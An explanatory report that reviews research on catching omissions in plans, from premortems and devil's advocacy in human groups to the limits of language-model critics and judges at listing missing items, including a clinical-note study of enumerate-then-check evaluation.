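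Imagine that the hospital's purchasing clerk remembers a supplier cutting off customers who ordered too much during a shortage. If the clerk never mentions it, the plan omits a risk that someone on staff knows about. An AI critic that reads only the plan might raise the risk of hoarding from general knowledge, but it can't learn what this supplier did. Asking the staff will probably work better than asking a model for finding omissions of this kind.

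Group discussion still has some value. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* describes an experiment in which auditors looked for ways a client might be committing fraud. Brainstorming reduced the total number of ideas, but the teams produced more good ideas than their members had individually, including some that came up only during the session. The members could therefore prompt new ideas in each other as well as pool what they knew.

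### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem partly to get people to say what they already know. According to Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, one reason projects fail is that people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning. The exercise takes place before the project starts, and goes as follows:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
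2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, team members independently write down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until they have recorded every reason.
5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

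Klein gives two examples of what a premortem can bring out. On a team building algorithms for military planners, a member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so it would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. On another team, a senior executive noticed that there was too little time to prepare a business case before an upcoming company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff.

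In the laptop story, somebody already knew both the problem and its solution, and the premortem helped by getting people to speak. Having people write separately before anyone talks should also help with hidden profiles, because the clerk writes down what they remember about the supplier before the discussion settles on what everyone knows. These benefits depend on having several people who know different things and may be afraid to say them. Pretending that the plan has failed is a separate part of the method, and the only part that could carry over directly to a premortem-style prompt for a single AI model.

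### The claim of a 30% gain

To support the method, Klein writes that 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Many later accounts repeat this figure.

*The premortem*, a textbook chapter that compares Klein's sentence with the research, describes a more modest finding. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Klein added the word "correctly"; Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein's claim would be evidence about recall if it were accurate, but a longer list might contain more valid reasons or more bad guesses.

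Suppose the officer, who would normally list 12 of the 30 risks, lists 30% more in a premortem. Even if every extra risk is valid, recall rises only from 40% to 52%, and about 14 of the 18 missing risks are still missing. If every extra risk is invalid, recall stays at 40% and precision falls.

The popular explanation for the effect may also be wrong, because the gain in Mitchell and colleagues' research seems to have come from certainty about the event. Klein calls the technique "prospective hindsight", which suggests that the benefit comes from looking back from an imagined future. The instruction moves the event into the past, but it also makes it certain. If the certainty produces the gain, the officer could leave the failure in the future and say, "This rollout will fail next year. Why?"

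### Whether premortems find more risks

There is little research on the full premortem exercise, even though the method is popular. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, an MBA project on the technique, describes five studies and says they make up most of the empirical work since Klein's article. An online search for the technique that year returned 278,000 results.

Some of the studies did look at the risks people found. Dickinson reports that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) tested 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms and found that they identified more and better fraud risks with a premortem than with brainstorming. This is more relevant than a count of reasons because the scoring included quality. But the result is only a comparison of two methods, so it doesn't show what share of the possible frauds either one found.

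The experiment that comes closest to measuring recall is in Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), which *The premortem* describes. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six people. They trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, then gave every team the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

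The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew about some serious risks that the original planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know each team's method, checked which of these risks each team found. The premortem teams found more of them. They also proposed better changes to the plan and produced more "quality" risks, which the panel defined as those scoring above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

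The historical risks matter most in this result because, like an incident log, they record things that competent people had overlooked. The "quality" score is a weaker measure of completeness, since a dull risk that everyone should have listed could fail for lack of creativity even though omitting it might ruin the project. The experiment was also small, with 101 people in teams of four to six, which makes at most 25 teams divided between two methods. Like any incident log, the torpedo's history also leaves the total number of risks unknown.

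Brainstorming may be too weak a comparison for the premortem, because it doesn't require people to focus on failure. Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017), a master's thesis, compared the premortem with a method that asks people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions produced. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Much of the premortem's benefit may therefore come from being told to think about failure, at least when people already know the plan well.

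In both experiments, however, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. That may be more useful to the officer than a small difference in the number of reasons. If people mostly find technical faults with one method and problems with people with the other, using both will help them find a wider range of problems than using either one twice.

Peabody also tested the premortem on 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six field exercises. They used it for half of the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. With the premortem they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This is evidence that they performed better, but they may have committed fewer fouls either because they found missing risks or because they were more careful about the risks they already had in mind.

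EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems conducted over almost eight years at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. Its reviewers concluded that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. It is encouraging that so many real projects used the method, but these were practitioners assessing a practice they were recommending to others. An experiment that randomly assigns teams to different methods gives better evidence of what the premortem itself contributed.

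### Lower confidence is not higher recall

Several of the most cited studies did not measure risks. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or was in a control group. According to *The premortem*, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as the pro-and-con or cons-only lists did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

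Lower confidence is useful if the plan deserves less confidence. Since every student assessed the same plan, the experiment can't show whether a premortem would lower people's confidence more in a bad plan than in a good one. If it lowered confidence equally in both, the officer would be less confident but no better informed. Confidence may have recovered because the students had fixed real problems, or only because fixing the problems they had listed made the plan feel complete.

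By contrast, the experiment in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* found that teams assessed the risk of fraud as higher after brainstorming, especially when fraud was present. This is much closer to what an overseer needs, because the change in opinion depended on the facts.

Newer studies confirm the drop in confidence but provide little evidence about recall. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Confidence fell more among those who explained an imagined failure than among those who explained an imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals showed no significant difference in confidence or understanding. Keysor and colleagues took this to mean that working in a group did no harm, but an experiment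 that small could easily miss a moderate difference. They also wrote that the procedure "led to better idea generation", but the outcomes they reported were ratings of confidence and understanding, and they left counting reasons and solutions to future studies.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a much larger project, with three preregistered studies and a pilot involving 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a success. But it had a side effect, which was that people who imagined failing were also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

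This shift towards outside causes could help the hospital by bringing up shortages and nervous suppliers, since the officer listed only malfunctions. It might equally lead people to blame the supplier and overlook the hospital's own decision to let the agent order without a limit. Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals judging their own prospects. A team discussing a shared project may behave differently, because colleagues can object to an excuse.

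Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it either. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year developing a game. In their premortems, the teams produced an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. Premise 4 failed here even though the teams had raised the warning themselves, so we should be cautious about assuming that overseers will act on warnings from an AI critic.

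### Devil's advocates

Another old remedy is the devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a position whether or not they disagree with it. A group of enthusiasts running a premortem may produce only mild reasons for failure. Assigning a devil's advocate seems to solve this problem, because it makes pressing objections one person's job and protects that person from seeming disloyal.

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three ways for groups to analyse a business case. In the devil's-advocacy groups, some members made a recommendation and others criticised it. In the dialectical-inquiry groups, the critics also built a rival plan on opposing assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the case until they reached a consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions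 than consensus did.

Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. This matters for completeness because unstated assumptions are easy to leave unexamined. Having to build an alternative may force people to consider what the original plan left out, whereas a critic can fill the time by attacking what it says. But the quality of the assumptions doesn't show how many important ones were missing. The consensus groups were also happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, so an organisation may notice the drawbacks of organised conflict before the benefits.

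Schwenk (1990) combined the available experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* and found that, on average, devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation without any criticism. The evidence that dialectical inquiry beat the expert's recommendation was less clear. A devil's advocate can improve a decision by exposing a false statement, so the average improvement in decision quality doesn't show how often advocates supplied a missing consideration.

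### Assigned and authentic dissent

Instead of appointing a critic, a group can find someone who really disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the two. In some groups, one member sincerely held a minority view, while in others a member argued the same view as a devil's advocate. The researchers varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion. The authentic dissenter stimulated the others' thinking more than any version of the devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion matched the role.

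This study measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with after hearing the dissent, so it bears on missing options more directly than the business-case experiments do. However, it doesn't show what share of the missing options anyone found. In a related study from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more support for their original view. People who know that a critic is playing a role may treat the objection as an exercise in defending themselves.

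*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined an earlier stage, when a group decides what to read. The 201 participants were employees and managers from companies and public organisations, working in groups of three. In some groups all three had initially preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Half of the groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group favoured information that supported its preferred choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

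The bias is one way that omissions arise, though the researchers in that study didn't count them. A hospital committee that asks only for reports of successful trials will never see the report that mentions hoarding. The researchers also found that confidence helped to explain the effect. Groups with real disagreement were less confident and searched in a more balanced way. The lower confidence that a premortem produces might therefore lead people to look for more information, if they do the exercise before they finish searching. But Gandhi and colleagues' results show that people don't necessarily act on their doubts.

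The most informative experiment on completeness combined dissent with a hidden profile. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. As in Stasser and Titus's experiment, members could identify the best candidate only by combining facts they held separately. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate.

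A dissenter can therefore help without being right. Disagreement made the groups discuss the candidates more intensively and with less bias, which brought out facts that would otherwise have stayed with one person. Here the researchers knew exactly which information each member lacked, so the improvement can't be explained by vague ratings of quality. The result applies to facts that somebody in the group already has, and the group would still miss a risk that was new to everyone, however long they argued.

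An AI model told to object is more like an assigned advocate than a real dissenter, and people may discount its objections for the same reason. To get authentic disagreement, the officer would do better to invite the pharmacist who opposed the project from the start, and to ask everyone to write down their concerns before the pharmacist speaks.

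## Why models judge a given item better than they list the missing ones

In the studies by Bond and colleagues, people failed to list nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. Language models have a similar weakness. This matters for premise 2 because a critic has to raise hoarding when nobody has mentioned it. Researchers have tested models' ability to find what is missing on tasks much simpler than reviewing a hospital's plan, where the researchers know exactly what has been left out.

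### Finding deleted lines

In the simplest of these tasks, the model sees the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with 10% of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. These omissions are source-bound, and finding them takes no judgement because a simple program could do it by comparing the two versions.

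Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct items listed / (items listed + items that belong on the list)

Recall alone would not have worked, because a model could score 100% by copying out the whole original.

A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons in writing before it answers had the best average, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40.0%.

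Models found inserted lines far more easily than they identified deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on poems with deleted lines. Some of that difference may come from the choice of Harry Potter, since its sentences stand out in a poem or a block of code even to a reader who never compares the two versions.

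Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long deleted stretch is easier to reproduce than several scattered lines. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a fixed number of false alarms lowers F1 more when there are few real omissions. Under either explanation, a critic would probably be less reliable for an officer whose plan is nearly complete.

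The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first. Stronger models have come out since, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to how current models would do.

Newer models can still struggle with messy documents. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on similar tasks, but with stray spaces inside words, as often happens when software extracts text from scanned pages. On contracts and maths problems, moderate damage made all three models worse at finding deleted lines. The effect on finding inserted lines was generally smaller. Reasoning first consistently helped GPT-5.2, but in most conditions it did not help Gemini.

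### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. For each piece of text, the model forms a query, compares it with a key for every earlier piece, and takes most of its information from the pieces whose keys match best. A query can find an inserted line because that line has keys, but a deleted line has none in the edited copy. The line is still in the original, but to detect the deletion, the model has to search the copy for the matching line and register that it isn't there.

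To test this idea, Fu and colleagues marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code from 35.7% to 64.9%. The averages of two other models rose by 17 and 22 percentage points.

These gains are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it, because a marker also shows the model how many gaps there are and where, which would help a person too. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4% on number sequences without any markers, which suggests that the weakness is not a hard limit and that models may have ways around it. Models that reasoned before answering often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that they were reconstructing the original to find what was missing.

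*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that an evaluator who knew where to put a marker would already have found the gap, so markers don't help the safety officer.

### Judging and listing the same set

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the items a model lists with its judgements of each item separately. Suppose the rule is "contains a double letter" and the words are balloon, candle, coffee, garden, hammer, letter, planet and window. The acceptable set is every word that satisfies the rule, which here means balloon, coffee, hammer and letter. A membership judgement decides whether a single item satisfies the rule, such as whether "hammer" has a double letter. Set authoring means writing out the whole acceptable set.

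Suppose a model asked for the set writes "balloon, coffee, candle". It has found two of the four words and added a wrong one, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 57%. If the same model then answers eight separate questions and its only mistake is to accept "planet", its F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 4), or 89%. The model accepted "hammer" and "letter" when asked about them, though it had left both off its list.

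Chen and colleagues ran 240 tests of this kind, each with 15 words and one of four rules. A program computed the right answers, so the reference list was guaranteed to be complete. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, with size measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Parameters | F1 when listing | F1 when judging | Gap in percentage points |
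|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 25.9% | 59.9% | 34.0 |
| 7 billion | 40.5% | 65.7% | 25.2 |
| 14 billion | 47.5% | 76.1% | 28.6 |
| 72 billion | 48.3% | 76.9% | 28.6 |

Larger models were better at both listing and judging, and the gap between the two stopped shrinking. On rules about numbers, such as "divisible by 3", models scored 94% to 100% at judging but only 66% to 79% at listing. The gap varied between model families, and for Mistral 7B it was only 4 points on the word task.

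Lack of knowledge does not explain the gap, because the models had the rule in their instructions and understood it. When Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models to write the rule as a short computer program and then ran the program on the words, F1 was between 98% and 100%.

Instruction training also doesn't seem to have taught the models to keep their answers short. A 7-billion-parameter model without this training was no better at listing than the trained version (38.4% against 38.2%). It wrote 8.5 words on average when fewer than five were correct, so its answers were not too short.

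A more likely cause is the way a model writes a list. It produces one item after another, each depending on what it has already written, and it can stop before considering every candidate. Chen and colleagues also had models label all 15 words "yes" or "no" in a single answer, which forces a decision on each word. The 72-billion-parameter model then scored 71.4%, almost the same as with separate questions. The smaller models gained less.

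All of these tests show the model the candidates. The safety officer's critic has a harder job because nobody gives it a list of possible risks. Chen and colleagues came closer to that situation by asking models for every word that can express a given meaning and comparing the answers with WordNet, a dictionary database. As the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the share of WordNet's words that they listed rose from 23% to 58%, so even the largest left out about two in five.

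Precision is a less reliable measure on this task because WordNet is incomplete. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet lists only "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14-billion-parameter model missed "pilot", but it also lost precision for answering "prototype", which many English speakers would accept.

### Reviewing a list with planted errors

A critic usually reviews somebody else's list, so Chen and colleagues also tested how well a model corrects a list it didn't write. They took 240 sets of words from WordNet and made three versions of each: a correct one, one with two wrong words added, and one with two valid words removed. The model had to say which words to remove and which to add.

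The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. They readily added words, proposing about one even for each complete list, but most of their additions were incorrect.

The 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5% of the missing words, but much of its gain over the smaller models probably came from adding more words overall. It added an average of 5.5 words to lists that were already complete, about five times as many as the smaller models did, though some of those may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

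GPT-5.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, had more balanced raw scores. On the task with 15 words and a rule, it caught 94% of wrong entries and restored 64% of missing ones. However, when the list was already correct, it proposed a removal 64% of the time and an addition 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues subtracted these false-alarm rates, which left 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, though the 9 could be due to chance.

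That subtraction is somewhat harsh. GPT-5.1 earned credit for an omission only if it named the exact word the researchers had removed, whereas any addition to a complete list counted as a false alarm. The 9 points therefore probably understate its ability. The false alarms are still a practical problem, because if a critic adds something to more than half of all complete lists, the officer has little reason to think that an addition means a real gap.

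Critics sometimes leave out errors even when those errors are present in the answer they are reviewing. In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people classify the flaws in critiques by 35 language models. In feedback on a single answer, the most common flaws were missing some of the errors and giving poor suggestions or none. Those models are old. A critic can also notice an error without mentioning it, so the finding doesn't show how many errors the models failed to detect.

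### Why a missing entry is harder to challenge

Some of this difficulty would remain even with a perfect judge. Suppose an expert judges only the risks you name, and is always right about whether each one is real for the hospital. You could find the invalid entries on the officer's list by asking about all 12, but you would have to think of a missing risk yourself before the expert could confirm it.

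Chen and colleagues give a short proof of this. Suppose two hospitals have the same list of 12 risks, all valid. Hoarding is a danger at the first hospital but not at the second, perhaps because the second hospital's supplier rations orders. The expert gives the same 12 answers at both, so unless somebody asks about hoarding, you can't tell from those answers which hospital has the incomplete list. The same holds for every other risk that nobody names, so a reviewer who cannot ask about everything can't certify that a list is complete.

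This applies to people as much as to models, though a reviewer may well think of hoarding through luck or skill. If the officer knew from an outside count that the plan had 30 risks, they could tell that a list of 12 was incomplete, but not what the other 18 were. Capture–recapture has the same limitation, since it can only estimate how many risks are missing.

A review that only removes entries can therefore raise precision but never recall. After several rounds, the officer's list might contain fewer doubtful risks and look more professional, but it would still omit hoarding.

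Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions together with lists of acceptable answers. Among the faults that a commercial grading system found in those lists, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong entries. As the question-writing system reviewed its own lists, wrong entries became less common and omissions more common. But when the grading system marked the same open-ended questions again, it repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts, so the ratio of roughly ten omissions to one wrong entry is a rough indication at best.

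### Generating more candidates and filtering them

If models judge better than they list, an obvious remedy is to have a model list many candidates and then judge each one. Chen and colleagues tried this on the synonym task. They had each model answer ten times with some randomness, pooled its answers, and asked the same model to accept or reject each word. The final lists were no better than those from a single attempt, although the researchers had predicted that this method would close the gap. For the 72-billion-parameter model, F1 was 14.3% with the method and 16.8% without it.

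Part of the problem was that even after ten attempts, no pool contained more than 55% of WordNet's words, and a filter can't add the missing ones.

The filter also worked poorly. One reason is that a judge's precision depends on how many of the candidates are valid. Let b be the valid share, t the chance that the judge accepts a valid candidate and f the chance that it accepts an invalid one. Then

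precision after filtering = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

If a judge accepts 80% of valid candidates and 20% of invalid ones, and half of the candidates are valid, then 80% of those it accepts are valid. If only 5% of the candidates are valid, that figure drops to 17%. The 72-billion-parameter model's pool was close to the second case. Only 4.5% of its words were in WordNet, and filtering raised that share only to 9.4%. A model's own mistakes are probably also harder for it to reject than the wrong answers researchers choose for a test, since it already produced them as plausible answers.

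This is discouraging for an officer who plans to ask a critic for 200 possible risks and have the same critic pick out the real ones. But the synonym task may exaggerate the problem, because WordNet omits some valid synonyms, which makes precision look worse than it is. More attempts did help when the model was shown the candidates. On the 15-word task, pooling 16 attempts by the 72-billion-parameter model raised recall from 54% to 84%, although asking separate questions raised it further, to about 98%.

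### What changes when models reason first

Most of these results come from open-weight models that answered immediately. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which greatly narrows the gap between judging and listing on the word task. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 67.3% to 97.6%, and its gap fell from 25.9 points to 0.8, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the gap fell from 8.0 points to 3.5.

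Chen and colleagues argue that written reasoning lets a model go through the words one by one and apply the rule to each. This turns listing into a series of judgements, which requires a rule the model can state briefly and apply to any candidate.

Results were mixed where no such rule existed. Chen and colleagues asked both models to write test suites, sets of automatic checks that should accept every correct version of a program and reject faulty ones. They then compared how well each suite sorted correct programs from faulty ones with how well the model judged the same programs itself. Reasoning cut the gap between the two from 27.4 points to 9.6 for Opus. It didn't help GPT-5.1, whose gap went from 30.9 to 44.1, a change small enough to be chance.

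The test suites are a poor stand-in for lists of risks, though. A closer look at suites written by a smaller model showed that 70% rejected a known correct program because they expected the wrong result. One suite demanded an error message for badly formed input, which the specification never mentioned. These suites excluded correct programs by adding false requirements, which is an error of commission, unlike a critic's failure to think of a risk such as hoarding.

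### When there is no rule to apply

Reasoning worked on the word task because a short rule identified the right answers and there was a finite list of candidates to check. The officer's problem, finding the real risks of an ordering agent, has no such rule or list. A reasoning critic can still write down and weigh possible risks, but only the ones it thinks of.

The synonym task is the closest of Chen and colleagues' tests to this situation because it gives the model neither a rule nor candidates. They did not run it with reasoning, so their results don't show how much reasoning helps with open-ended omissions. The 58% recall came from a model that answered immediately, and current critics may score higher.

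Code review, a realistic task without a compact rule, gives some evidence. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models reviewed 100 proposed code changes, and none found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. That figure measures overlap with the human reviewers, not the share of all real issues found, and the flagged issues can include ordinary mistakes as well as omissions.

Chen and colleagues' standard is also stricter than premise 2 requires. They asked for the complete set, but a critic that supplies half of what the officer missed may be well worth using. The difference between judging items and listing missing ones matters more for how the officer reads the critic's answers. If the officer names hoarding and asks whether it is a serious risk, the critic is judging a given item, which models do comparatively well. If the officer asks whether anything is missing and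 the critic answers "no", the officer should give that answer much less weight, because it depends on a search the critic may have done badly.

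## Replacing "what is missing?" with a list of checks

Critics are better at judging a named risk than at thinking of one, so one remedy is to give them a list of items to check. In this method, called enumerate-then-check, a person or a model first lists what ought to be present, and the critic then looks for each item separately. The most detailed test of it is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes. Sebastian Fox and three colleagues did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems.

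### One planted error in each note

Some clinics use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The usual automatic check is a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues asked whether judges notice source-bound omissions, which are things in the transcript that the note leaves out.

The researchers needed notes that they knew lacked a particular fact. They could not assume clinicians' notes were complete, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way, and most differed in several. So they had one model extract a sheet of facts from each transcript and other models audit the sheet, then repaired the notes to match. From each repaired note, which they called the clean twin, they made flawed copies that each differed from it in one respect.

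This produced 500 pairs, none involving real patients. In 298, the flawed note omits a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement. Most of the results below come from 495 of the pairs, including 293 omissions.

Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The 293 omissions therefore consist of 150 complete removals, 86 where a fragment of the fact remains in the note, and 57 where the note still states the whole fact elsewhere.

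### Comparing two notes and judging one

The first measure in the study, paired discrimination, compares a judge's scores for the flawed note and its clean twin:

paired discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

The best of the eight basic judges in the study gave the flawed note a lower score in 43% of the omission pairs, the same score in 41%, and a higher score in the remaining 16%. If ties count as half, its accuracy is about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

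The eight judges covered every combination of three choices. All of them checked whether the transcript supported the note, and half also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times. The judges' paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

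Paired discrimination overstates how well a judge would do in practice, because a clinic that receives a note has no clean version to compare it with. The second measure is therefore the share of notes with an omission that a judge flags when it sees one note at a time. That share means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean notes that the judge flags. The judge with the best paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged at least 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the clean ones.

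### Rewording, voting and automatic optimisation

Three changes each raised paired discrimination on omissions by a few hundredths on average: asking explicitly about completeness, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, and asking the question eight times. None made a judge usable on single notes.

Composo's existing commercial judge was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help. The most successful rewording added an instruction to report clinically significant omissions, which raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false alarm rate stayed at about one clean note in eight.

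Fox and colleagues then used GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. In the main experiment, one winning prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the notes used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on notes held back from the selection. Another gained 0.4 points on the held-back notes, far less than the normal variation between runs.

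These failures come from one family of GPT models answering without reasoning. Given one of the same basic prompts, a Gemini model at its minimum reasoning setting flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of clean ones, so an open-ended question can work to some extent with a better-suited model. The Gemini model was still much better at detecting commissions, with paired discrimination of 0.96 against 0.68 for omissions.

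### Checking one fact at a time

The method that worked best in the GPT family repeats what the researchers had done to build the test:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
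3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. The system then takes a second look at the facts marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Hiding the note in the first step prevents its contents from shaping the list. People who saw a fault tree with missing branches treated it as nearly complete, and a model that had read the note might treat the note similarly.

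The fourth step matters because simply averaging the answers into a coverage score hides the omission. Clean notes scored 95.3% on average and notes with an omission scored 92.9%, since one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On the held-back notes, a cut-off on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same answers with the same false-alarm rate. On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of notes with an omission, with 2.7% false alarms. It caught 39.7% of the notes that lacked a critical fact.

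The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A judge that had to answer separately for each fact on a similar list reached 0.786. A safety officer who pastes a checklist into a prompt and asks for a general opinion would therefore probably get less than half the benefit.

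A cheaper version uses a single prompt, produced by an early GEPA run, that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The judge did poorly with this prompt when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and 58.9% of those that lacked a critical fact, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. This version cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step system.

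The four-step system costs more, but it identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a clinician can quickly look for it in the note. The single prompt only gives a score below 10, so the clinician has to reread everything. However, the four-step system is poor at catching commissions (invented statements), because adding one doesn't remove any listed fact. A clinic would need to run another judge alongside it to catch them.

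### What the flags are worth

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, and 100 of them have an omission like those in the study.

| | Four-step system | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 25 | 37 |
| Notes with an omission, not flagged | 75 | 63 |
| Clean notes flagged by mistake | 24 | 56 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 40% |
| Share of unflagged notes that have an omission | 8% | 7% |

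The flags are useful, because a flagged note is four or five times as likely to have an omission as a note picked at random. But the clinic can infer very little from the absence of a flag, because 7% or 8% of the notes that pass the check have an omission, compared with 10% of all notes.

The number of false flags is uncertain because the study had only 112 clean notes. Its 95% confidence intervals range from 8 to 68 false flags for the four-step system and from 28 to 111 for the single prompt.

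The results were considerably different on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier audit had verified an omission in 87 of them. The four-step system flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the notes in which the audit had found no omission. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the audit missed.

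With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with verified omissions and 5% of the others, so a clinic would need a sample of its own checked notes to choose the cut-off. The four-step system flagged 45 of the notes with verified omissions, and in 34 of those it named a fact that matched the audit's finding, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

### More reasoning, and facts stated twice

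The single-prompt result may mean that judges just need more time to think. A high reasoning setting raised an ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Also giving the judge the list of facts raised it to 0.699, still below the 0.786 from separate checks. Reasoning produced almost no improvement with a hand-written prompt containing eight worked examples.

This benefit is smaller than the one from reasoning on Chen and colleagues' word task, perhaps because no short rule identifies the facts a clinical note needs.

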